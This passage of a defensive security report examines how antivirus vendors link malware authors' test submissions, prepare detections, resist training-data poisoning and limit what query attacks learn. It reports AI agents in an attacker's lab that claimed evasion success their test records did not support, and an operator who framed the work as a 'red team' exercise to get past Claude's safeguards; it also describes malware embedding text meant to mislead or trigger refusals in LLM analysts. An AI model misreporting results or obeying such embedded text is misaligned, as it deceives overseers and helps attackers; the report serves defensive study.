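### Linking probes with fuzzy hashes

To connect probes that are days or weeks apart, the vendor needs a short description of each file that it can store and search quickly. Fuzzy hashes are the obvious candidate. According to *Half-Moon Cookie* (2026), the most common fuzzy hashes for malware are TLSH, ssdeep and sdhash, and their accuracy depends on how similar two hashes must be to count as a match. Vendors already have the necessary data. Parikh and colleagues listed two Microsoft models that used only fuzzy hashes, one with more than 10 million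 features.

Padding is a serious weakness here too. *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025) found that ordinary and fuzzy hashes identified only 16–20% of malware samples as similar to others. Many files with different hashes had the same content in the parts that revealed their purpose. *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means* (2025) concluded that none of the similarity hashes it examined handles evasion effectively.

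Fuzzy hashes can also link files that have nothing to do with each other. If 0.2% of unrelated pairs match, as in the open-source collection, and the vendor compares a new file with one day's 4.7 million new malware files, it should expect

4,700,000 × 0.002 = 9,400 false links.

A stricter threshold would remove many of these, but would also miss more heavily altered probes. Similarity to legitimate software also doesn't prove that a file is harmless. *On the Role of Similarity in Detecting Masquerading Files* (2024) compared about 700,000 malware samples with groups of customers' files that were probably legitimate, and 703 of the samples closely resembled one of those groups.

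Searching for similar files is manageable if the vendor avoids comparing every pair. In *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (2022), a method that compared all pairs could not process a day's files within 24 hours. With another method, which arranged TLSH hashes in a search tree, the number of comparisons for *n* files grew roughly with *n* log *n* instead of *n*². Poliakova and Yuzifovich (2022) described a similarity graph of 100 million files, with millions of new samples arriving each day. They updated the graph by comparing only the new samples with the known ones. This suggests a vendor could search months of history, although neither example had to return a verdict while a customer waited.

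### Adding code and submitter information

The best evidence from real submissions comes from *Needles in a Haystack*, in which Graziano, Canali and colleagues looked for malware authors among the users of Anubis, a public sandbox. They started with 32 million submissions from 2006 to 2013 and kept only files that individual users had submitted and that neither Symantec nor VirusTotal had seen earlier. Removing packed files, whose code stays compressed or encrypted until the program runs, left 121,856.

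The researchers grouped files that had an ssdeep similarity above 70% and were submitted no more than seven days apart. If file A resembled file B one week, and B resembled file C the next, all three went into one group, so a group could follow a project for months. This method avoids comparing each file with every earlier submission, and it tolerates gradual change better than directly comparing the first and last versions. The researchers found 5,972 groups with an average of 4.5 files.

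Within each group, they compared the code. Their software replaced details such as memory addresses with general labels, then checked which functions two files shared and which the author had added or changed. In one group, somebody submitted three versions within 15 minutes, each less than a minute after compiling it. The second version had a new function that stopped the program if it detected the sandbox, and the third changed only that check. An analyst can learn much more from such a comparison than from similar hashes.

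Graziano and colleagues then trained a model on 157 groups that an expert had labelled. It used the code comparison and the files' behaviour, names, compilation times and information about the submitter. In cross-validation, it detected 97.4% of the groups that came from malware development and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the others. The false positive rate is uncertain because there were only 91 other groups, and it rose to 11.1% when the researchers divided the data differently.

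Over six years of data, the model flagged 3,038 groups, or about 1.4 a day, which human analysts could easily check. But this was a small service whose users mostly had some reason to suspect their files. The test also doesn't show how well the model would separate malware authors from honest developers, because the groups it had to distinguish from malware development were typically sets of ordinary malware variants. At an antivirus vendor, honest software projects would be far more common.

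Packing limits the method further. The researchers removed about a third of the remaining executable files because they were packed, mainly to be able to verify their results. Criminals who use a crypter before testing would often be submitting packed files. A vendor can sometimes recover the code by running the file in a sandbox, but this takes much longer than computing a hash.

More sophisticated comparisons of programs don't necessarily work better. Liu, Fleischmann and colleagues also tried jTrans, a neural network trained to compare functions, on the open-source collection. Its average similarity was 0.77 for files from the same project and 0.66 for files from different ones, which leaves a lot of overlap. MalConv, a network trained to recognise malware, separated projects even less clearly. They used both networks without adapting them, so a vendor might do better with a model trained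 on successive versions of the same program.

Information about the submitter can connect files whose contents no longer match. Graziano and colleagues linked files submitted from the same network address or email address within the same week, which added 10,811 isolated files to their groups. Because many of these links could be coincidental, they left them out of the automatic detection and used them only to help an analyst investigate. One of their most useful signals was whether the program connected back to the submitter's network. Malware authors sometimes have a program do this to test whether stolen data would reach them.

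Antivirus vendors have some of the same information in their telemetry. Parikh and colleagues first noticed the fake certificate traffic because their models could not classify an unusually large share of queries from Windows 8, and Trend Micro recognised Scan4You by its network addresses. But both cases involved a lot of traffic, and a single malware author with a few test machines would stand out much less.

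These signals are most useful together. If the vendor compared a new file with only 1,000 others from the same network, instead of 4.7 million, the expected number of false links would fall from 9,400 to 2. It could then compare the code of the remaining matches. This narrow search would miss an attacker who sends each probe from a different network, so the vendor would also need a slower search across all customers, with a stricter threshold for the hashes.

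## Learning from test samples before customers are attacked

A vendor that has connected a series of probes has several unfinished versions of one program, in the order the author made them. It can study how the program changed and prepare a detection for the finished malware. This takes several steps, which the vendor has to complete before the attack to protect the first victims.

### From a captured probe to a released detection

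The vendor first needs the file itself, so the service has to request an upload before the attacker deletes the file or disconnects the machine. The vendor then links the file to earlier versions, using fuzzy hashes, code comparison and information about the submitter.

Next, the vendor has to confirm that the program is malicious, which can be difficult if the author hasn't added the harmful part yet. In the Anubis sandbox, Graziano and colleagues found four versions of a program that somebody had submitted within a few hours, followed by a fifth file in a different programming language. The fifth file contained the whole fourth version and planted it inside another running program. Months or years after the submissions, 37 of 50 products on VirusTotal flagged the fifth file, but none flagged the first four. An automatic system that relied on existing detections would have learned nothing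 from those four.

The vendor then looks for what stays the same across versions. The four early versions had 172 functions on average and shared 169 of them. Many shared functions probably came from the programming language's standard library, which harmless programs also use, so the vendor has to exclude those. If *V*₁ to *V*ₖ are the sets of functions in *k* versions, and *B* is the set of functions known from harmless software, the useful ones are

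*C* = (*V*₁ ∩ *V*₂ ∩ … ∩ *V*ₖ) \ *B*.

If, say, 150 of the 169 shared functions also occur in harmless programs, the other 19 are candidates for a detection rule. Each further version of the malware can only shorten this list, and the functions that remain are more likely to survive the attacker's next change. If none remain, the vendor can instead look for behaviour that stays the same across versions, such as sending passwords to an outside server.

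A hash of the captured file would block only that version, which the attacker will probably never use. A rule that requires several of the 19 functions could also recognise later versions, but it might match harmless software that the vendor has never seen. The vendor therefore tests the rule on a large collection of harmless files, and can then run it on live traffic for a while without blocking anything. The hour of live traffic in Parikh and colleagues' test contained about eight million harmless instances. A rule that wrongly flagged one in a million would cause about eight false alarms an hour at that volume, which analysts would have a fair chance of noticing before release.

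Customers can benefit from a new cloud rule at their next query, but must download a new client rule before it can protect them. Attackers who keep testing may discover the new detection and change the malware again.

### The detection has to arrive before the attack

Let *W* be the warning time, from the capture of the first useful probe to the start of the attack, and let *L* be the time the vendor needs to release a detection. If *L* is shorter than *W*, the detection is ready when the attack starts. If *L* is longer, and the attack reaches its targets evenly over a period *D*, the share of targets that the attacker reaches after the release is

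1 − (*L* − *W*) / *D*,

as long as the release comes before the attack ends. The following table assumes that the vendor needs 24 hours and the campaign lasts 72.

| Vendor captures the first useful sample | Vendor releases the detection | Share of targets reached after release | A single target attacked at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days before the attack | 4 days before the attack | 100% | Protected |
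| 12 hours before the attack | 12 hours after it starts | 83% | Not protected |
| 1 hour before the attack | 23 hours after it starts | 68% | Not protected |
| When the attack starts | 24 hours after it starts | 67% | Not protected |

In the last row, the vendor has seen no probe and learns only from the attack itself. One hour's warning improves on this by about one percentage point. A captured probe helps most when the attacker targets a single company, because no earlier victims provide a sample, but only if the warning is long enough.

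The figures in the table also depend on the detection recognising the finished malware every time. If it does so only half the time, the vendor protects half as many targets in every row.

Automatic systems can respond in much less than 24 hours. Microsoft's service blocked Bad Rabbit 14 minutes after the first download, and at that speed an hour's warning would be plenty. But the service only needed to block exact copies of a file it already had. Preparing a detection for a version the attacker hasn't made yet is harder, and a mistake would affect more harmless software.

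### How much warning do public submissions give?

In the Anubis study, the model flagged 3,038 groups of files as malware development. Antivirus products on VirusTotal detected malicious files in 1,474 of these groups, including 1,082 groups of trojans, 83 of backdoors and 45 of botnet programs. Many of the other groups contained small programs that only collected information about the sandbox. Graziano and colleagues checked 20 randomly chosen flagged groups by hand and found no false positives, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate as high as about 14%.

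Symantec later detected 228 of the files on customers' computers, on average 135 days after they were submitted to Anubis. Some infected more than 1,000 computers in 13 countries. If a vendor had recognised the files at once, it would typically have had more than enough time to prepare a detection, even if that took a month.

However, the average probably overstates the useful warning. Graziano and colleagues say the 135 days include the time Symantec took to develop a signature, so some files may have infected computers before Symantec detected them. A few very long intervals can also raise the average even if many were short. The 228 files that turned up later were only about 3% of the files in the 1,474 malicious groups, if those groups had the usual 4.5 files each. The true share is higher because Symantec's data covered only a sample of computers, but many malware authors had presumably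 changed the file again before using it. Graziano and colleagues listed the need to link a probe to the final malware as a limitation of their method.

They also searched Anubis for files from 12 well-known campaigns of targeted attacks and found that at least one file from each had been submitted before the campaign became public. The interval was one month for Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and 44 months for the spying program Regin. But these files were already in use when somebody submitted them, so the submissions weren't necessarily tests. In a later post for Cisco, Graziano added that vendors had usually detected such threats within hours but hadn't connected them with the campaign. The 44 months therefore measure how long it took to understand an attack, which matters to investigators but is a poor guide to how early customers could have been protected.

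In *Android Malware Development on Public Malware Scanning Platforms*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues looked for malware authors on VirusTotal. Over 102 days from October 2015, they processed information about 153 million submissions. Downloading and analyzing every Android file would have taken too long, so they worked in two phases.

In the first phase, a simple statistical model flagged 3,078 of the 85,899 submitters who had uploaded Android files, using each submitter's history without opening the files. The signals included whether most of the files were new to VirusTotal, whether their names looked like those of test builds, and whether fewer products detected each successive version. In the second phase, the system downloaded the flagged submitters' files, compared their code, appearance, behaviour, signing certificates and internal timestamps, and confirmed 1,625 submitters as malware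 developers. The researchers checked 406 of them by hand and found two mistakes, about 0.5% of those checked. The remaining 1,623 confirmed submitters had submitted 13,855 files from 83 countries.

The 0.5% error rate might not carry over to an antivirus vendor's traffic. One rule counted a submitter as confirmed if a file had been built less than 24 hours before its submission, which would also be true of an honest developer checking a new build. One of the two mistakes was a developer testing versions of a chat app. The correct cases were not all criminals either. One was a penetration tester from a university in Singapore who had 13 accounts and was researching how to evade antivirus products.

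Of the files, 8,833 (64%) initially had no detections on VirusTotal. The researchers examined 890 of these and concluded that all were malicious. They judged 752 by their similarity to known malware, and analysts examined the other 138 more closely.

Huang and colleagues also measured how quickly vendors reacted. In December 2015 they began rescanning the files they had collected by then, of which 7,789 were undetected. Three weeks later, products had started detecting fewer than 500 of those 7,789 files. They had started detecting only two of the 198 files that the researchers had already confirmed as malicious. Vendors evidently often didn't examine these files or didn't recognise them as malware, though some products might still have blocked them on a customer's phone.

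The study doesn't trace when the files reached victims, so it gives no equivalent of the 135 days, but it does show how fast testing can be. In 99 series of related files, a later version had fewer detections than an earlier one, and 45 of these series reached zero detections. Twenty-six of those 45 did so within about 20 to 30 minutes. A vendor that compares files once a day would notice such a series only after the malware's author had finished testing, though perhaps still before the attack.

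Both studies use data from 2016 or earlier, and Graziano and colleagues expected some malware authors to move to private scanners once the research became public. New malware still appears on VirusTotal during development. Elastic Security Labs' *TELEPUZ* describes a program that had been operating since late April 2026, with large numbers of builds reaching VirusTotal every day. The builds showed that the program was developing rapidly, but it was already spreading widely, and victims or researchers may have uploaded them. The case shows how a vendor can follow a program's development, but it doesn't show that public submissions gave advance warning.

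### The test lab that Sophos found

In May 2026, Sophos discovered a lab where an attacker tested malware against endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which record activity on computers and send it to the vendor so that analysts can investigate attacks. Sophos found the lab because one of the attacker's machines was sending it this data. The unfamiliar machine had appeared in a customer's Sophos account and was triggering alerts about malicious files in a folder named "test". Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* explains that analysts followed the alerts to a collection of attack tools, scripts partly written by AI, and a complete history of the project's code.

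The attacker had set up several virtual machines, which are simulated computers that are easy to reset. One ran Sophos' product, another ran CrowdStrike's, and a control machine had no EDR product, so the attacker could check whether a file worked at all. Another machine was the server from which the attacker would control infected computers. The project also targeted Microsoft's Windows Defender.

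About 12 AI agents did much of the work through Cursor, a commercial programming tool. One agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, handled the main operations and set rules for the others. Another tested files against the security products, and the rest did jobs such as writing documentation and setting up machines. The agents' instructions were to read published security research, extract attack techniques, try them in the lab and report the results. The attacker described the project as a "red team" exercise, an authorised simulation of an attack. Sophos thinks this description was probably a way around Claude's safeguards.

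The project produced nearly 80 modules that tested more than 70 evasion techniques. A person still reviewed the results and directed the next round. Sophos found no sign of AI inside the malware. The agents mainly sped up the work, reducing weeks of manual effort to days, according to Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026).

The agents first reported that most attempts failed, and later that almost all the modules could evade the EDR products. The recorded test results didn't support the later claim. Rafe Pilling, Sophos' director of threat intelligence, suggested in Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* that the model had probably made some of it up, though he said Sophos lacked the data to fully explain the discrepancy. The evasion rate is therefore unknown, and the number of modules measures only how much the attacker tried.

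Sophos reports that the same operator later used the lab's output to deploy ransomware and steal data, so the threat was real even if the agents exaggerated their success. Pilling said the group was active worldwide, including in the United States, but did not name it because investigations were continuing.

The case clearly shows that a vendor can find a test lab through its own telemetry and learn what an attacker is preparing. Sophos examined the tools, the tests and the articles that the agents had read. It is much less clear whether this protected customers in advance. Sophos listed detections related to the threat but didn't date them, and many are named after widely used attack tools that it may have detected already. It doesn't report blocking a later attack with a detection based on the lab. It also doesn't say whether the later ransomware victims used its product, so those attacks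 don't show that its protection failed.

Faster testing also gives vendors less time to react. A vendor that needs four days to prepare a detection can finish in time if it notices the first probe and the attacker needs three weeks to perfect the file, but it may finish too late if the attacker needs only two days. But agents that try dozens of techniques produce many more files and alerts than a careful person would, and the alerts exposed this lab. Sophos considers the case unusual because the attacker left the whole project on a machine that Sophos could examine.

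### Other attackers who tested on connected machines

A similar mistake exposed another group's tools to Palo Alto Networks. While helping a client respond to an extortion attempt, the company's investigators found two computers that the client didn't recognise (Thomas, Cruz and Dinh, 2025, *TA PHONE HOME*). The attackers had installed old versions of Palo Alto Networks' EDR product on them to test a tool for disabling security software. Both machines were still connected to the client's account, so the investigators could inspect them and retrieve files.

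The investigators recovered several copies of the tool, videos of it running against different products, and a list of network addresses with passwords, some of which probably belonged to other victims. An invoice and a name visible in the videos led them to a programmer in Kazakhstan, whom they identified with moderate confidence as one of the tool's sellers. They couldn't establish whether he had taken part in the attack.

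The discovery came too late for the client, because the investigators found the machines only after the extortion attempt. Thomas and colleagues write that the discovery helped them protect other organisations, which is plausible since the tool was on sale to other criminals, but they don't say how many attacks they stopped. The case is also only partly relevant to classifiers, because the tool tried to switch off protection rather than make a file look harmless.

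Cybersecurity News' *Threat Actor Installed EDR on Their Systems, Revealing Workflows and Tools Used* reports a similar case, in which an attacker evaluating security products installed the security company Huntress's agent on an attack machine. Within hours, the agent had recorded signs of malicious activity, and the machine's browser history showed how the attacker looked for targets.

In all three cases, attackers left a connected security product on a machine that also held their tools. Vendors can learn a great deal from capturing such a test machine, but these cases don't show how often that happens or how many customers benefit. Vendors are more likely to publish their successes than the cases they missed, and they have nothing to report about attackers who test offline.

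### Retraining on captured probes

A detection rule covers one malware project. The vendor may also teach the classifier to recognise the same disguise in other malware by adding the attacker's test samples to its training data. Captured test samples have an advantage over the artificially altered ones that researchers use for adversarial training, because they show which changes real attackers make.

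But a handful of probes has little influence on a model that learns from millions of files. Five probes would make up less than 0.0002% of a collection the size of *EMBER2024*. The vendor can give them more weight, for instance by counting each one 1,000 times, which would raise their share to about 0.16%. If the attacker padded the probes with material from a popular harmless program, however, the extra weight might cause the model to treat that material as a sign of malware. Adding harmless files that contain the same material, labeled as harmless, should reduce this risk.

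To test whether retraining helps, the vendor can leave the newest probe out of the training data. A model retrained on the first four of five versions should give the fifth a higher malware score than the old model did, without flagging more harmless files. There seems to be no public data on how often retraining on captured probes passes this test.

Training a model to catch disguised malware can also make it worse at detecting other threats. In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, Hoffman (2021) gives the example of a system that detects malware's network traffic, which may become worse at recognising ordinary malicious traffic after training on disguised traffic. Hoffman also warns that when a vendor continuously trains one model on data from many customers, events on one customer's network affect the protection of all the others. An attacker could exploit this by sending false data.

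### Microsoft's fake certificate traffic

In 2017 attackers tried to manipulate what Microsoft's models learned about a digital certificate. Software publishers use certificates to sign their programs, and a certificate gains a good reputation when it has been used to sign many apparently harmless programs over a long period. A model may then be less likely to flag a new file signed with it. Parikh and colleagues describe how the attackers sent artificial traffic to build such a reputation quickly, presumably so they could later sign malware with the certificate.

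The attackers had correctly guessed that time, the amount of traffic and the certificate were among the most important features. While investigating the unclassified Windows 8 traffic that gave the attack away, Microsoft's team also found smaller attacks that used unsigned files.

Microsoft responded by adding models that used additional features. The attackers had made their fake traffic look normal only in the ways they had thought of, so the new models could separate it from real customers' data, and the combined models removed it from the training data. Deleting the traffic from one report would not have been enough, because a model retrained on the remaining copies could still have learned to trust the certificate.

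This is good evidence that attackers try to poison commercial systems and that a vendor can filter out at least one such attempt. The slides don't report whether any malware benefited from the certificate before Microsoft noticed, or how much genuine traffic the filter also removed. Microsoft discovered the attack because it was large enough to disturb the overall statistics. A slower attack would have been harder to notice, but would have taken longer to build a reputation.

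Attackers can also poison a system in the opposite direction, by submitting malware that contains parts of a popular harmless program. A poorly designed automatic system may then learn to detect those parts and block the harmless program. This is another reason to remove everything known to appear in harmless software before writing a rule.

### Making the system harder to poison

Vendors can wait before deciding that a file is harmless, as Joyce and colleagues did for at least 30 days when labelling their data. Meanwhile, customers may report problems and other vendors may recognise the file as malware. But delaying every new detection by 30 days would defeat the purpose of studying probes. It makes more sense to release narrow rules quickly when evidence of malware is strong, and to take longer before trusting files and certificates or retraining the main model. The drawback is that honest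 developers' new programs stay unknown for longer.

As another safeguard, Parikh and colleagues recommend keeping the proportions of malicious and harmless files in the training data fixed. Suppose a vendor has 3 million malicious and 7 million harmless files, and an attacker adds 2 million fake files that look harmless. If the vendor trains on everything, the share of malware falls from 30% to 25%, and the model may become less likely to classify files as malware. Always selecting 30% malware prevents this shift. But 2 million of the 9 million files labelled harmless, or 22%, are still fake, so the model can still learn to treat their shared features as signs that a file is harmless.

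Limiting how many files the vendor accepts from each source deals with this remaining problem. If the fake files came from 1,000 machines and the vendor accepted at most 20 from each, only 20,000 would enter the training data. They would make up about 0.3% of the harmless files if the limit removed few genuine ones. An attacker who controlled 100,000 infected computers could still get all 2 million files accepted. Attackers can also easily avoid limits on individual accounts by opening more accounts. Huang and colleagues found that 234 of the submitters they identified fell into 78 groups with similar files, which suggests that some authors used several accounts or network addresses. The vendor should therefore apply limits to groups of related accounts where it can recognise them.

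Parikh and colleagues also monitor incoming telemetry for unusual patterns before using it for training. For example, a sudden rise in files signed with one new certificate could come from an attack or from the successful launch of a new game. Analysts have to decide which it is, or at least keep the data out of training until the cause becomes clearer.

Combining several models limits the damage if false data corrupts one of them. In Parikh and colleagues' tests, adding 10 classifiers that gave random answers lowered the combined model's detection rate only from 96.18% to 95.85%. The false positive rate for harmless instances rose from 0.87% to 0.91%. The researchers considered this increase negligible, but it amounts to about 385 more false alarms per million harmless instances, far more than an antivirus service could accept. The increase would probably be smaller at the stricter threshold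 of a real product. Random answers are also easier to ignore than those of a model that an attacker has trained to make one particular mistake.

People can review only a small part of this. The two-phase search on VirusTotal confirmed about 16 submitters a day, which a team of analysts could manage, but nobody can check each of the 4.7 million times a day that Microsoft blocks a new malware file. Analysts are most useful where one wrong decision would affect many customers, such as when a rule matches a common program or a new certificate is about to become trusted. Hoffman notes that close supervision also makes it harder for a system to keep up with new malware. An attacker could exploit this by flooding analysts with suspicious but unimportant files while preparing the real attack.

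### Malware that tries to mislead AI analysts

Vendors can learn from test samples faster by having language models do some of the analysis. According to Sophos, models that reason through a case can reduce hours of investigation to minutes when the attack follows a known pattern. But these models read text from the file, so an attacker can include text written to manipulate the analysis.

Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, examined 84 malware samples from four families that Cisco Talos had collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The samples contained messages in ordinary language that had no effect on the program but might influence an AI model. One script included a message telling AI models that the script was harmless and needed no analysis. In Fetterman's tests, the best techniques changed the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs.

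Attackers can also try to make the model refuse to continue. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) describes a case that ESET named GuardBreaker, in which a Russia-aligned group put a request about building a nuclear weapon into a comment in a malicious script. The group apparently wanted to trigger the model's safety rules so that it would stop before analyzing the rest of the file. There is no public evidence that this fooled any particular product.

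A success rate of 35% would be serious if a single answer from a model could clear a file. If the vendor ran the analysis three times and investigated further whenever one run found malware, the attacker would have to mislead all three runs. If the runs were independent, the attacker would succeed about 4% of the time (0.35³). Runs of the same model on the same text are unlikely to be independent, so the vendor would do better to combine the model with a sandbox and a classifier that don't follow written instructions.

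Fetterman recommends building these systems to treat text inside a sample as evidence, not as an instruction. BugsToday adds that a refusal should lead to further investigation and never to a clean verdict. The messages can help the vendor, because they have to be readable to influence the model and few harmless programs have reason to include them. Over 15 months, Fetterman found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four attackers. A vendor could search for this text to find new samples, though a match wouldn't prove that they came from the same author.

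## Limiting what a tester learns from each verdict

When a cloud service blocks malware, it protects the customer, but if an attacker is testing the file, the block also reveals that this version was detected. The vendor often can't tell a test from a real attack, because an attacker's test machine and a victim's computer send much the same query. Removing the warning message wouldn't help, because the tester can still see whether the program runs.

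Information theory gives a rough measure of how much each answer reveals. In the earlier example, 2% of an attacker's variants passed. A verdict of malware or clean then carries an average of

−0.02 × log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 × log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.14 bits.

A score with 100 equally likely values would carry log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, almost 50 times as much. Real scores are less evenly spread, so the difference is smaller, but hiding the score still withholds a lot of information. However, the attacker is looking for a clean verdict, which the vendor can't hide without blocking a file it considers clean.

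| Measure | What the attacker loses | What an honest customer risks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the score | Signs that a change nearly worked | Less detail when investigating an alert | Good for images, indirect for malware |
| Add noise | Reliable comparisons between similar files | Wrong verdicts, if the noise affects them | Experiments on images |
| Delay the verdict | Time | Waiting, or running an unchecked file | No public experiments |
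| Return false or inconsistent labels | Confidence in the answers | A blocked program or an infection | A few experiments, mostly on other problems |
| Record the detection silently | Secrecy | Some privacy | Real cases, but no experiments |

### Hiding scores or distorting them

Hiding the score inconveniences customers the least. They need to know whether a file is safe to open, and seldom care whether it scored 0.93 or 0.99. An administrator investigating an alert may want the score, but the vendor can reserve it for its own analysts or include it in a later report.

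*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) puts the number of queries needed to attack an image classifier at dozens when the attacker sees scores and thousands when the attacker sees only labels. Hiding the score probably helps malware classifiers less. McFadden and colleagues' Android attack needed only 7.4 queries on average without access to a score. The simpler attacks that Rashid and Such used to test MalProtect also relied only on verdicts, and their average evasion rate was above 70% against six classifiers without stateful detection. Hiding the score also doesn't stop an attacker from counting how many products detect a file.

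Some services have to return a score because their customers use it, so researchers have tried to make scores less useful to attackers by adding random noise. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) reported that adding a little noise to each image neutralised most query attacks and hardly affected accuracy. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) showed that the protection depends on the size of the defender's noise relative to the small changes the attacker makes to test the classifier. More noise gives better protection but also causes more mistakes on ordinary images.

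An attacker can remove much of the noise by submitting each version several times and averaging the scores. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, and a change to the file lowers its true score by 0.01. If the attacker queries both versions *k* times, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of

0.05 × √(2 / *k*).

With one query per version, the noise in the comparison is about 0.07, which hides the improvement. With 200 queries per version, the noise falls to 0.005, and the attacker can usually see that the change helped. The comparison now takes 400 queries instead of two, so noise can greatly increase the number of queries an attack needs even when it doesn't prevent the attack.

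Dashtbani and colleagues tested averaging against several defences on 2,000 small images. Their own defence multiplies the model's raw outputs by a random number *m* before converting them into probabilities. With two classes whose raw outputs differ by *d*, the reported score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*m* × *d*)).

If *d* is 1 and *m* is 0.5, the attacker sees a score of 0.62. A better variant might have a *d* of 0.8, but if *m* is 5 for that query, its score is 0.98. The attacker would wrongly conclude that the variant was worse. Because *m* is always positive, it never changes which class is more likely.

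| Defence | One query per step | Five queries per step | Ten queries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the image | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Noise added to the raw outputs | 56.5% | 66.4% | 69.9% |
| Random scaling, *m* from 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% |
| Random scaling, *m* from 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% |

These are the attack's success rates within 1,000 steps. In a separate test with no defence, the same attack fooled the classifier every time. The figures for image noise suggest that Byun and colleagues were too optimistic, at least about attackers who average the classifier's responses. Random scaling held up better, and the widest range worked best. But multiplying by numbers in the hundreds pushes nearly every score close to 0 or 1, so the attacker sees little more than the label.

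Another approach is to return false scores without randomness, so that the attacker can't recover the true scores by averaging repeated queries. An earlier defence called AAA changes the scores so that they rise in places where they should fall, and an attacker who follows them gets stuck partway. Dashtbani and colleagues raised the attack success rate against AAA from 45.8% to 81.4% by reversing direction after 10 steps without progress, although successful attacks then took an average of about 2,900 queries instead of 115.

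*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes a more systematic way to choose the false scores. A program calculates which small changes to the image would lower the true score fastest, then looks for false scores that would lead the attacker in a different direction. It keeps the predicted class the same and limits how much the scores can change. If the two directions differ by an angle θ, the attacker misjudges a very small random step with a probability of about θ / 180°. On 10 small images, the average angle stayed between 25° and 28°, so the attacker would misjudge about 15% of such steps.

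With a limit of 1,000 queries, the defence reduced one attack's success rate on small images from 87.8% to 4.2% and another's from 99.4% to 30.7%. On a larger image model, Javeri and colleagues also tried the averaging and reversing attacks, and judged each defence by whichever attack succeeded more often. That attack succeeded in 30.1% of cases against their defence, 36.2% against random scaling and 40.5% against AAA. Neither attack was designed specifically for the new defence, so its advantage may not last.

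These methods would add little to an antivirus product. When a model only separates malware from harmless files, Javeri and colleagues' formula can't lead the attacker in a new direction, because there is only one other class. It can only flatten the score, which comes close to hiding it. Random scaling could move a file's score across the detection threshold. With a 90% threshold, for example, scaling with *m* = 0.5 would lower a score of 0.95 to 0.81, and the file would no longer be flagged. To avoid this, the vendor would have to decide the verdict from the true score first, and might as well send only that verdict.

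Noise that affects the verdict itself would be much worse. The image noise that Dashtbani and colleagues tested lowered one model's accuracy by 0.8 to 3.4 percentage points. Even if noise caused false alarms on only 0.01% of harmless files, Microsoft's service would have produced about 230,000 false alarms a day at its 2018 query volume.

### Delays, false answers and silent recording

Delaying verdicts slows an attacker who needs each one before choosing the next change. If every verdict took an hour, an attack with 7.4 queries would take more than seven hours instead of minutes, and the vendor would have that much longer to prepare a detection. The attacker could save time by testing several variants at once, or by using an offline copy of the product to discard weak ones.

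Delaying verdicts by an hour would hurt customers more than attackers. Microsoft's client holds a suspicious file for only 10 seconds by default, and few people would wait an hour to open a document. If the product let the file run in the meantime, malware would have an hour to do damage. Bad Rabbit, for example, reached nine customers in 14 minutes. A vendor could delay verdicts only for files that look like part of a series of variants, but this would mostly affect software developers, who might have to wait after every new build. There seem to be no published experiments on how much delays reduce evasion.

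A vendor can deliberately give false answers in either direction. Answering "malware" to every query in a suspicious series, as MalProtect does, denies the attacker the clean verdict that would end the search, but it can also block an honest developer's program. Answering "clean" to known malware might persuade the attacker to stop testing and launch a file that the vendor already recognises. To be convincing, however, the product would have to let the malware run on the machine that submitted it, and that machine might belong to a victim. A company that receives one variant after another in a determined attack can look very much like somebody testing malware, and a false "clean" verdict would let the malware run there during the attack.

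Most of the research on false labels concerns people who try to copy a model by collecting its answers. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) describes a method that mixes the true prediction *y* with a misleading one, η:

*y′* = (1 − α) × *y* + α × η.

The defender chooses α, and a higher value gives more protection but less accurate answers. With a true malware score of 0.95, a misleading score of 0.05 and α = 0.2, the result is 0.77. At a threshold of 90%, that would turn a malware verdict into a clean one. The method also suits its original problem, model copying, better than malware testing, because someone copying a model needs many correct answers, while a malware author needs only one file that gets past the classifier.

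Inconsistent labels are easier to detect than false ones. In a simulation, *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) compared an attacker who believed every answer from a randomised classifier with one who submitted each probe repeatedly and discarded any whose answer changed. The second attacker's success rate was 16.7% higher. Rashid and Such list false and inconsistent labels, alerts to administrators, account bans and refusals as possible responses to an attack, but they tested only the malware verdict and left comparing the responses to future work.

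A vendor can silently record a detection, return the normal verdict, and investigate in the background. The attacker still learns whether the file passed but no longer tests it in secret, and customers keep their existing protection. Trend Micro's five-year monitoring of Scan4You is an example.

Silent recording becomes harder once the vendor has a new detection, because the attacker will notice the detection at the next test. The vendor could withhold it from everyone until the attack starts, but a late reaction would leave the first victims exposed. It could also release the detection to every machine except the suspected test machine, so that the attacker keeps getting clean verdicts for a file that all other machines now detect. Those verdicts would be false, so this would be reasonable only with strong evidence about who owns the machine, such as Sophos had for the lab it found. In ordinary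 cases, the safest choice seems to be hiding the score, returning the true verdict and recording the rest.

### A different model for each customer

Vendors can also make a test less informative by ensuring that the tester and the victim face different models. Klein and Peters proposed this in *Defeating Machine Learning* at the Black Hat conference in 2015. They pointed out that an attacker who buys a security product can be confident that every other customer has the same model and that it won't change during testing, so persistence is enough to defeat it.

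Klein and Peters propose training each customer's model on the vendor's files and some of the customer's own, particularly those that the original model had misjudged. The original model was trained on 20,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious programs. Klein and Peters trained ten variations, each with 1,000 additional harmless local files that the original had wrongly flagged. On average, these models wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless test files and missed 3.2% of malicious ones, about the same as the original's 2.1% and 3.3%. They also flagged only 6.7% of the local files.

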